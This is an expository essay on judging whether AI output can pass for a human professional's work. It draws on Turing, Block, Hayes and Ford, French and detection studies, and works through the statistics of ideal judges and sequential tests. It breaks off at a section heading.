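# Who judges whether AI can pass for a human worker, and what passing shows

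## The test, its judge and the measures used

A model passes an indistinguishability test if a judge cannot reliably tell its output from a human's. The best-known example is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. Some people now draw a different conclusion from such tests, that a model can take over a professional's work if nobody can tell its reports, code or legal advice from the professional's. Whether that follows depends a good deal on who the judges are.

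Whether a language model passes as a human worker depends on who judges its work. Suppose a model writes a forty-page technical report on the condition of a road bridge from inspectors' measurements. A passer-by who leafs through it sees clean prose, tables and a list of repairs, and has no grounds for saying that a machine wrote it. A bridge engineer can tell, because the report recommends a repair that nobody in the trade would attempt on that type of steel. A statistician who knew exactly how likely an engineer and the model each were to write any possible report could tell even without that mistake. The model uses "in addition" slightly more often than engineers do and varies its sentence length slightly less, and thousands of such small differences over forty pages would make her all but certain.

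The passer-by is a typical judge, a person with no special skill in the task or in recognising AI output. The engineer is an expert judge, but expertise in the task and expertise in recognising AI output need not go together. An editor who reads chatbot prose all day may quickly spot the model while knowing nothing about steel, and an engineer who has never used a chatbot may notice only the blunder. The statistician is an ideal judge, a hypothetical person whose performance is the best anyone could achieve with the same evidence. Detection software is a bounded judge, an algorithm with limits on its size, running time or access to the model and its output.

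### What a tester has to fix

The choice of judge matters, but nearly as important is the choice of comparison human, the person or population whose work is compared with the model's. A model's bridge report may pass when compared with the work of a graduate in her first month but fail when compared with that of an engineer with twenty years' experience on bridges.

The comparison human also needs instructions. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Robin Hill says that despite all the commentary on Turing's game, she has seen no inquiry into what the hidden person should do. She asks whether that person may lie, dismiss a puzzle as silly or sulk, and whether he or she can win or lose. Hill argues that if the practice differs from one test to the next, nobody is running a conscientious test. This matters in practice because a bored comparison human who types one-word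 answers makes the model's task much easier.

The channel determines which evidence reaches the judge. Typed text hides a voice and a face, while a document file may carry an editing history that reveals its origin before the judge reads the text. The length of the test limits how much evidence there is, and the rules about questions limit which evidence the judge may seek. Incentives affect how carefully the judge looks. A volunteer with nothing to gain from a right answer may guess after two paragraphs, whereas a client who will have to pay to fix any mistakes has reason to read every page.

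The test also needs a pass mark. A judge who guesses between two candidates is right about half the time, so "cannot reliably tell" might mean 50 per cent accuracy, 60 per cent, or the accuracy judges reach on a comparable task. Testers may also count a pass whenever the judges fail to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, but this rule makes passing easier when there are fewer verdicts. For example, guessing produces thirteen or more right answers out of twenty about 13 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so a tester with only twenty verdicts would have to count 65 per cent accuracy as a pass.

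### Static and interactive tests

The test with the bridge report was static, because the judges read finished output and could not ask for more. In an interactive test, the judge asks questions and sees the answers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains what difference this makes. Someone who reads a finished essay has to infer the process that produced it from fixed words, while an interrogator can pursue a surprising answer, return to an inconsistency, or drop a line of questioning that leads nowhere. The freedom to adapt cannot make the best possible interrogation less informative, since the interrogator can still ignore the answers and work through a fixed list, and it may make it much more informative.

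This claim is about the best possible questioner. A tired recruiter who asks a few favourite questions may well learn less from five minutes of chat than from an hour with the report.

An author who passes the static test may still be unable to answer a client's questions about the work. Much intellectual work reaches its users as a finished document, which makes the static test seem natural for the workplace, but clients also call to ask why the load limit fell from forty tonnes to thirty, or what would change if traffic doubled. Schnell makes a similar point about teachers, who may care less about where an essay came from than about whether the student understands the argument. An oral exam provides fresh evidence of that understanding, though nerves and verbal fluency also affect the result.

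### Turing's judges

Turing's game is interactive. In its first form, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing changed several parts of the game in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

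| Part | Turing's 1950 paper | The 1952 discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One interrogator, "average" in the forecast | A jury "who should not be expert about machines" |
| Comparison human | A person who plays alongside the machine and helps the judge | A man who sometimes takes the machine's place |
| Channel | Typed messages between separate rooms | Typed answers from a distant room |
| Length | Five minutes in the forecast | No time limit; each jury judges "quite a number of times" |
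| Questions | Almost any subject, but no practical demonstrations | Anything, including accusations of being a machine |
| Pass mark | As many wrong identifications as when a man imitates a woman | The machine deceives "a considerable proportion" of the jury |

Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. These famous numbers are part of a prediction, not rules of the game. The rule for scoring is comparative, and Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), stresses that the game between man and woman supplies the baseline.

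In the broadcast, Newman asked about a match with no questions barred, and Turing said success was at least 100 years away. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, cites this answer to dispute the common belief that he expected a machine to pass around 2000. Turing may have changed his mind, but the two forecasts also concern different tests. The forecast for 2000 was about a five-minute test in which the judge could still be right seven times in ten, which is easier to pass than the broadcast's repeated sessions without a time limit.

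Turing deliberately excluded some experts from judging. Besides the rule for the BBC jury, Copeland points to an earlier paper, *Intelligent Machinery*, in which Turing proposed a version of the test confined to chess and wanted a "rather poor" player as the judge. Copeland thinks the same reasons exclude experts on minds. He uses this point against the cognitive scientist Robert French, who had suggested unmasking a machine by timing how quickly each candidate recognises a word after seeing a related one. People recognise "butter" faster after "bread", and French argued that a machine without human experience could not reproduce the whole pattern of such effects. Copeland also replies that the interrogator may only ask questions, not bring equipment to measure reaction times.

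*Intelligent Machinery* also gives a reason to care who the judge is. Turing wrote there that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. One person may find a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

Turing proposed his test as a tractable substitute for the question "Can machines think?", not as a way to decide whether machines could replace workers. In the broadcast he suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid begging the question. A sample exchange in the 1950 paper shows how much the test differs from a hiring test. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the candidate pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Such a mistake helps a machine pass as human in the imitation game, but in a bridge report it could lead to a collapse.

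### Odds, surprise and two coins

Measuring how much a judge could detect, and not only how much some judge did detect, requires some probability theory. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and these add up to one. Schnell pictures two such distributions as lotteries over all possible essays, one for human writers and one for the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a report gives the probability of the whole report under the model.

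The distribution of human writing is harder to define. A schoolchild in an examination, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language do not plausibly draw from the same distribution, and Schnell concludes that human prose has no single distribution. A tester who picks a human for comparison therefore also picks the distribution that the model has to match.

An example with coins avoids this difficulty. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time stands for the human writer, and a fair coin stands for the model. The judge sees a series of tosses from one of the two coins and has to say which coin produced it.

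The likelihood ratio measures what a single throw is worth as evidence. It is the probability of the result under one source divided by its probability under the other. Heads favours the biased coin by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails counts against it with a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. To combine this with what the judge believed beforehand it helps to work in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 75 per cent becomes 3 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

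$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The ratios multiply for independent throws. Seven heads and three tails give $1.2^7 \times 0.8^3 \approx 1.83$, so a judge who began at even odds now has odds of 1.83 to 1 in favour of the biased coin, a probability of about 65 per cent.

The starting odds can matter more than the evidence. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19. If half of all essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 95 per cent chance of being AI-written. If only one essay in a hundred is, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16 per cent. A tester therefore has to decide how often the judge will face a machine, and whether to tell the judge.

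Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-likelihood ratio of heads is about +0.182 and that of tails about −0.223, in units called nats (the unit for natural logarithms). When somebody throws the biased coin, heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, so the average evidence per throw in favour of the truth is

$$0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}.$$

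This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the biased coin from the fair one. It determines how quickly an ideal judge becomes confident. Here that happens slowly, because each throw moves the log-odds by about 0.2 in one direction or the other, but heads and tails mostly cancel out, leaving an average change of about 0.02 per throw.

If the judge knows the exact odds of both coins, and each is equally likely to be the one thrown, the best possible guess is right 55 per cent of the time after one throw, about 63 per cent after ten and about 84 per cent after a hundred. Suppose the fair coin passes as the biased one when the judge is right less than 70 per cent of the time. It then passes at ten throws and fails at a hundred.

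Cross-entropy loss connects all this to how developers train language models. The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and cross-entropy loss is a language model's average surprise per token at human text. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, reduces this loss. In the coin example the model gives heads and tails 0.5 each, so its surprise is always 0.693 nats. A perfect predictor of the biased coin would still average 0.673, because the throws really are random; this floor is the entropy of the source. The remaining 0.020 is the KL divergence again. With $p$ for the human distribution and $q$ for the model's, the general identity is

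$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p,q)$ is the cross-entropy loss and $H(p)$ the entropy. Better training cannot lower the entropy of human text, so whatever it takes off the loss it takes off the divergence.

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters, however. The divergence in the loss is averaged over human text, whereas a judge who reads the model's output gathers evidence at the rate $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, which is averaged over the model's text. The two rates are nearly equal for the coins, at 0.0201 and 0.0204 nats, but they can differ greatly. If a model predicts human text very well but once in a thousand pages writes something no human ever would, its loss is low, yet an ideal judge identifies it with certainty the first time that happens.

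*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), a report for the research organisation Epoch, makes the judge an explicit parameter in estimating when models could replace human labour. It rates a model by its k-performance, the average number of samples or tokens a given judge needs to identify it at a stated confidence. The same model therefore scores higher with a human expert than with an ideal judge.

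## Does fooling a judge show that a model can do the work?

Knowing that nobody can tell a model from an engineer helps an employer only if passing is connected with doing the work well. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that a model indistinguishable from a human worker must be at least as competent as one. One can argue that a model that did the job worse than the comparison humans would not pass, because its work would contain some defect that theirs lacked, and the judge could use that defect to identify the model.

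An employer may want to go further and give the model work that a person would otherwise do, with no person redoing it. This is substitution, and the argument for it needs five premises:

1. Any defect that matters shows in the output.
2. The judge would notice the defect and count it as a sign of the model.
3. The judge sees enough of the work for the defect to turn up.
4. The comparison humans are competent.
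5. The tested task is the job.

If all five premises are true, a model that passes can do the job about as well as the comparison humans. Barnett and Besiroglu think a model could almost certainly automate a task in the extreme case where its behaviour is impossible to distinguish from a person's. Real tests are far from that extreme, and any of the premises may be false.

### Defects that stay off the page

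Suppose half of all bridges of a certain type have a cracked weld. Engineers inspect each bridge and correctly report whether its weld is cracked. A model with no access to the bridges writes equally fluent reports and puts "cracked" in half of them at random. The two piles of reports have the same statistics, so even an ideal judge who sees only the reports can only guess which pile is the model's. Yet about half of the model's reports are wrong. The engineers' reports differ only in that they match the bridges, and the judge can't check that without some evidence from the bridges.

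The same problem arises when a paper is taken as evidence of the research behind it. For the task of writing scientific papers, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest using the length of an average paper as a rough guide to how long a model's output has to go undetected. But a model can describe an experiment that nobody ran and fill the tables with plausible numbers. If a paper is good, and neither fraudulent nor manipulated to produce significant results, then whatever produced it must have carried out the research, but a reader often cannot tell from the text whether a paper is fraudulent. She may have to see the laboratory records or repeat the experiment. A paper is better evidence of the work in pure mathematics, where the whole proof is on the page and a competent reader can check it.

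In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can respond sensibly to anything an interrogator types for an hour but that, he argues, has no intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A large enough team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party responds sensibly throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes.

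Nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour holds a hundred sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only has to be possible in principle. Another objection is that the machine's list runs out after an hour. He answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A further objection comes from the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns how a machine works inside.

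An employer can accept Block's argument and still hire the machine. A client with an hour of questions gets sensible answers and may not care whether the adviser is intelligent. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that passing proves intelligence than against the claim that it proves competence. But how the machine works starts to matter to the employer once the job goes beyond the test. The list has no answers for a second hour, and because the programmers finished it beforehand, it contains nothing about this morning's inspection.

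Block also imagines a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. A club that hired Jones because of those games would find that he could not play as well against a single opponent, because he would have no moves to copy. A tester therefore has to make sure that the model passes without help that it will not have at work.

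### Judges who notice too little

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford object that the rules of the imitation game do not specify anything about the judge, although success depends on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. They write that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. A judge who finds no difference between a person and a machine may have failed to ask the right questions, or there may be no difference. Testers also cannot say in advance how hard a judge should look.

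A simple program can fool a judge who is not looking for faults. Block gives the example of Eliza, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It searches for keywords and gives stock responses to them, so a user who mentions her father gets a question about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Her request is not evidence that Eliza could treat patients. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits, so whether it passes depends on how suspicious the judge is.

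A pass is stronger evidence that a model is sound when the judge catches more of the bad ones. Suppose an employer thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or defective, and sound models always pass. If the judge catches nine defective models in ten, a pass lowers the probability that this one is defective from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the judge catches only two in ten, the probability is still about 44 per cent. A tester can estimate the catch rate by slipping in reports with known mistakes. This only partly answers Hayes and Ford, because a tester can plant only the kinds of mistakes she has thought of.

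The judge also has to interpret the mistake correctly. An error in a bridge report can look human, like the wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange. An engineer who has to guess whether a person or a model wrote the report may notice the error but attribute it to a tired colleague, which makes her more likely to pass the model.

### Too little work, the wrong people or the wrong task

How much of the work a judge needs to see depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how serious they are. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to distinguish from another grandmaster. The vast majority of games are shorter than that, so they expect the program to play about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better. That conclusion is reasonable if the program's mistakes are small and frequent, but less safe if they are rare and serious, because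 a program that gives away its queen once every few hundred moves may look like a grandmaster in most games.

A pass also shows only that the model resembles the people in the comparison. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model that writes long pieces of software similar to those on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in all relevant respects, including whether the code compiles. They say such a model must have learnt basic programming in some functional sense. But GitHub also contains buggy and abandoned code, and a model that matches it faithfully will write some of that too. If an employer would not hire the average contributor, a pass gives them little reason to use the model.

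The test may also reward skills that the job does not need. Hayes and Ford point out that even in people, intellectual talent need not go with skill in conversation or debate. A machine playing the imitation game has to constantly manage the impression it makes and hide any inhuman talents. One program that won the Loebner competition, a public contest based on Turing's test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford conclude that such a test calls for "an artificial con artist". This objection applies less to the static test with the bridge report, because the report is part of an engineer's job. But an engineer may also have to decide what to inspect and explain to the owner why the bridge should close, and the report tests neither directly.

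### Competent work that fails

A model can also fail the test and still be good at the work. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, a board game that a model can play very competently in a way that is easy to distinguish from a human's. They therefore treat the difficulty of copying people only as an upper bound on the difficulty of reaching human performance. Write $C_{\text{copy}}$ for the computing power it takes to train a model that passes, and $C_{\text{work}}$ for the least it takes to train one that can do the job by any method. If passing implies competence, copying people is one way of getting a competent model, so

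$$C_{\text{work}} \le C_{\text{copy}}.$$

There may be much cheaper ways, since a Go program has no need to learn human habits.

A weak judge passes models that cannot do the job, so $C_{\text{copy}}$ may be lower than $C_{\text{work}}$, which would make the bound false. A very strong judge makes the bound more likely to be true, but may raise $C_{\text{copy}}$ so much that a forecaster can learn little from it about when models will be able to do the work.

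A very strong judge can reject competent work because the best evidence that a model produced it may have nothing to do with its quality. Barnett and Besiroglu note that even a single-pixel difference could give an ideal judge strong evidence that a model produced an image. Using "in addition" slightly too often in a bridge report could also give a model away, without making the report less useful to the bridge's owner. Human judges make similar mistakes with less evidence. Hayes and Ford report that some judges in the Loebner competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

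The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad writes that we believe other people have minds because they are indistinguishable from us "in all the relevant respects", and notes that people have interpreted these respects in different ways. If the question is whether a model can write a bridge report, the load limit it gives is surely relevant and how often it uses "in addition" is not, but an ideal judge would use both to decide whether a person or a model wrote the report.

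Robert French argues in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that Turing's test detects only human intelligence, though he accepts that anything that passed it would be intelligent. He compares it to a test for flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can certainly fly if they can never tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Helicopters and jets fail this test, as do bats and hummingbirds.

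French's interrogator can expose a machine with questions that have little to do with reasoning. Before the test, she asks a group of people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. She then asks both candidates the same questions and picks as the human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French thinks "Flugblogs" sounds terrible because people unconsciously associate it with words such as "ugly" and "blob", and they acquire these associations over a lifetime. He also argues that banning such questions would not solve the problem, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) argues that a machine could pass a rigorous test only if it had lived as humans do, in an essentially human body.

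Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body can answer such questions using statistics from a very large text collection. If Turney is right, French was wrong about what a machine needs to pass, but French's parable still applies to work. A model may calculate a bridge's loads correctly without rating "Flugly" as people do, or rate it as they do and get the loads wrong. French thought it hopeless to repair the test to measure general intelligence, and suggested looking at abilities such as learning, generalising and making analogies instead. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he argued that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

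### How an imitator can do better than its models

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives five reasons why a model that learns by imitating people can outperform them.

Noise is the simplest. Suppose three engineers estimate the load a beam can carry as 36, 40 and 47 tonnes, and the true figure is 40. Their estimates are off by about 3.7 tonnes on average, but the average of their estimates, 41, is off by only 1 tonne. A model that gives the average answer does better than the typical engineer, though not the one who said 40. It cannot correct a mistake that all three share, such as overlooking the same corrosion.

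This improvement also makes the model easier to detect. If it always answers 41 where engineers' answers vary, a judge who asks several times will notice. A model that also copies the variation passes the test, but it then makes the engineers' errors.

People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question can sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology, so how useful this is depends on whether the people who write most about a subject understand it. Cunningham adds that training a model on answers by paid writers who are not experts may make it worse at using specialist knowledge.

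A model may also interpolate, combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Or it may start from better assumptions about what patterns to expect, which Cunningham calls priors. He imagines a model that learns from astronomical records and finds a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Finally, a model may learn tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but cannot put into words. Many people can recognise a good summary more reliably than they can write one. In an experiment Cunningham cites, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

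Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". In the weakest, the model's error is no larger than the average person's, which a model that imitates people can easily achieve because their answers are noisy and they specialise in different things. In the strongest, the model does at least as well as the best person on every question, which would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he found little clear evidence that imitation had produced superhuman performance, partly because many benchmarks use human answers as the answer key, so a model that improves on those answers loses marks.

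### Detectability and quality

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether text that is harder to detect is also better. It studies decoding, the procedure that picks each token from the probabilities a language model assigns. Many decoding methods first discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the *k* most probable. In the human texts studied, about 18 per cent of tokens fell outside a model's ten most probable and about 8 per cent fell outside its top fifty. A model restricted to its top ten or top fifty tokens could not have produced the ones outside that limit at those points.

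For the main experiment, they generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings, and compared these with 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news. They trained simple classifiers only on how predictable each text was to a separate language model and how little it repeated its phrases. The classifiers reached an average AUC of about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Given a random machine text and a random human one, a classifier would rank the machine text as more machine-like about 97 per cent of the time.

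The signs of machine writing depended little on how capable the model was. A classifier trained only on text from GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, reached an average AUC of 0.949 on five newer models, while classifiers trained on each of those models averaged 0.950. Decoding settings made more difference. When top-k sampling went from keeping one token to keeping fifteen, the AUC fell from 0.988 to 0.924 with the same models.

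Garcés Arias and colleagues compared detectability with quality using 300 human ratings on a five-point scale from an earlier study. The rank correlation between a text's quality and the classifier's estimate that a machine wrote it was 0.097, with a p-value of 0.092. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means that they have no consistent relation. If the ratings were independent, the data are consistent with a true correlation between about −0.02 and 0.21, so the less detectable texts in this sample were not noticeably better.

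The averages for different decoding methods are consistent with this. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable, was the easiest method to detect and had an average rating of 2.00. Contrastive search, which penalises repetition, was much harder to detect at some settings, with an AUC as low as 0.53, barely better than guessing. Its average rating was still only 2.30, compared with 3.26 for the human texts. That average covers all the contrastive search settings, so it does not show how good the text was at the least detectable ones.

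There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to professional work. The texts were at most 256 tokens long, and the six models were far weaker than the best available in 2026. Most of the ratings may also have been too low to show how detectability relates to quality among good texts. The classifiers used only two features and could not tell whether a word suited its context. The experiment still shows that a low score from this kind of detector is a poor reason to think a text is good.

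### Two questions for the judge

An employer who wants to know whether work is good enough to use can be misled by asking a judge whether a person or an AI made it. The employer needs an acceptance test, in which the judge decides whether the work is good enough, regardless of who made it. Judges in some evaluations of professional work already assess quality this way.

Block considered a similar change to Turing's test, in which the judge would say whether each candidate was as intelligent as an average human instead of picking out the machine. He thought this was circular as a definition, because it defines intelligence by what judges consider intelligent. He also expected some judges to mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. The circularity is less of a problem when judging work, since an engineer can compare a load limit with measurements and a programmer can run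 the code. Prejudice is harder to remove, because a client who dislikes machine prose may reject a sound report even when asked only about its quality.

A feature of a report can also matter for judging who wrote it but not for judging its quality, or the reverse. If the model writes "in addition" twice as often as engineers do, each use has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the model and adds about 0.69 nats of evidence that the model wrote the report, but it doesn't affect the bridge's safety. If engineers and the model overlook a certain kind of crack equally often, the oversight has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence about who wrote the report, but someone judging its quality should still reject it.

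## The ideal judge, who knows both distributions

An ideal judge knows exactly how likely the comparison human and the model each are to produce any possible output. Nobody knows this about engineers or any other writers, but if the ideal judge can't identify the model from a given amount of work, no other judge can.

### One output, one guess

Suppose a tester picks the human or the model at random, with equal chances, shows the judge one output $x$ and asks where it came from. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability that the human produces $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model does. If the judge answers "human", she is wrong whenever the model made $x$, which adds $\tfrac12 q(x)$ to her overall chance of error. If she answers "model", she adds $\tfrac12 p(x)$ instead. She does best by naming whichever source makes $x$ more probable, so that only the smaller amount counts against her.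 Adding up over all possible outputs gives the smallest possible error:

$$R = \tfrac12 \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\} = \tfrac12\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\right], \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

The second step uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no output could come from both.

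A cleverer judge can't get a lower error than this, because she has to answer for each output, and either answer adds at least the smaller of the two amounts to her error. Guessing at random adds a weighted average of the two, which is no better. Processing the text first doesn't help either. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023) point out in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* that a detector that scores a report and decides from the score can at best equal a judge who uses the whole report.

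We can work through the sum for two throws of the coins from earlier. Two heads have a probability of 0.36 with the biased coin and 0.25 with the fair one. One head and one tail, in either order, have 0.48 and 0.50, and two tails have 0.16 and 0.25. The smaller probabilities for each result add up to 0.89, and the best judge is wrong half that often, or 44.5 per cent of the time. The second throw hardly helps her, since after one throw she was wrong 45 per cent of the time.

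Schnell derives the same formula and points out that perfect detection requires the distance to be exactly 1, which means that no text could come from both sources. But a bridge report that lists three standard repairs in standard wording could come from either.

For long texts nobody can calculate the total variation distance, since the sum runs over every possible text. The KL divergence is easier to work with, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

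$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses this inequality to argue that detection works only until models come close enough to human writing. How close they must come depends heavily on the length of the text. If a model differs from human writers by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over fifty tokens is 0.5 nats, so the distance is at most 0.5 and no judge can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. At 200 tokens the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the judge's accuracy. A forty-page report at 500 words a page has over 23,000 tokens, so the inequality guarantees the 75 per cent limit only if the divergence is below about 0.00002 nats per token. A model can therefore be practically undetectable in a paragraph but easy for an ideal judge to detect in a report.

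If the judge may ask questions, the formula applies to the whole exchange, and the judge can choose questions that make the distance larger. Schnell writes the best achievable error as $\tfrac12[1 - \sup_\pi \mathrm{TV}(p^\pi, q^\pi)]$, where $\pi$ is a strategy for choosing each question based on the answers so far. Suppose an engineer and a model answer nineteen of twenty standard questions identically, but the distance between their answers to the twentieth is 0.8. A judge who sees the answer to one question picked at random is right at most 52 per cent of the time, while one who knows to ask the twentieth is right 90 per cent of the time.

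### Reading until the evidence is strong enough

Often a judge doesn't have to decide after a fixed amount of text. She can read on until she is confident. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a procedure for this, the sequential probability ratio test:

1. Start at even odds, which is a log-odds of 0.
2. After each token, add the log-likelihood ratio $\ln(q/p)$, using the probability that each source gives to that token after the text so far.
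3. Stop and answer "model" when the total reaches an upper boundary $b$, or "human" when it reaches $-b$.

For confidence $\gamma$, the boundary is $b = \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. At 90 per cent confidence, $b = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$, so the judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way.

Liu (2024) notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the judge needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, the judge doesn't need to know how often engineers begin a sentence with a particular word if she knows that the model does so twice as often.

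In the coin example, the judge can stop after as few as ten flips if all are tails, or thirteen if all are heads. Usually the judge needs many more flips, because the odds go up and down.

The starting odds also affect how much the judge reads. If only one report in a hundred comes from a model, she begins at 99 to 1 in favour of a human, which is already past the 90 per cent boundary, so she would stop before reading anything. A tester who wants her to read the reports has to start her near even odds or require more confidence.

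### How long the judge has to read

The average length of the test follows from two facts. Let $N$ be the number of samples the judge sees before stopping, let $L_N$ be the total evidence at that point, and suppose for now that the samples are independent, like coin throws. When the model is the source, each sample adds $D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ to the total on average. Whether the judge looks at the tenth sample depends only on the first nine, so the tenth, if she gets to it, is still worth $D$ on average. Adding up over all the samples she sees gives Wald's identity:

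$$\mathbb{E}[L_N] = D \cdot \mathbb{E}[N].$$

The other fact concerns where the total ends up. Assume that the judge stops exactly on a boundary. Let $u$ be her probability of stopping at the upper boundary when the model is the source, and $v$ the same probability when the human is. Every sequence that ends at the upper boundary is nine times as probable under the model, so $u = 9v$. Every sequence that ends at the lower one is nine times as probable under the human, so $1 - v = 9(1-u)$. The solution is $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$. When the model is the source, the total therefore ends at $+\ln 9$ nine times in ten and at $-\ln 9$ once in ten, for an average of $0.8 \ln 9$. Dividing by $D$ gives

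$$\mathbb{E}[N] \approx \frac{0.8 \ln 9}{D} \approx \frac{1.76}{D}, \qquad \text{or in general} \qquad \frac{(2\gamma - 1)\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{D}.$$

When the human is the source, the same formula holds with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ in place of $D$.

| Confidence | Formula | Throws of the biased coin | Tokens at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 / D | 27 | 55 |
| 90% | 1.76 / D | 87 | 176 |
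| 99% | 4.50 / D | 224 | 450 |
| 99.9% | 6.89 / D | 342 | 689 |

At 0.01 nats per token, the ideal judge reaches 90 per cent confidence after about 150 words on average. Reaching 99 per cent takes about two and a half times as much text.

Readers who check these figures against the literature may get different answers. One line in Barnett and Besiroglu's appendix gives the boundary as $\ln\gamma$ instead of $\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. Liu has the judge stop at odds of 10 to 1 and gives the average test length as $\ln 10 / D$. This is about 22 per cent too long because it ignores the times the judge stops at the wrong boundary.

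The ideal judge uses the sequential test, which allows stopping early, and needs an average of about 87 throws to be right 90 per cent of the time. A judge who had to fix the number of throws in advance would need about 160. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

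This gives a precise version of k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to identify the model. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves. If an ideal judge needed that many at 90 per cent confidence, the program would differ from grandmasters by about 0.007 nats per move. If the evidence is spread evenly, a forty-move game would contain about 0.28 nats of it, and by Pinsker's inequality no judge could identify the player correctly from a single game more than 69 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, the program's k-performance would be about 640. A k-performance figure means little unless the tester also states who the judge is, the confidence required and what counts as a sample.

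### From training loss to reading time

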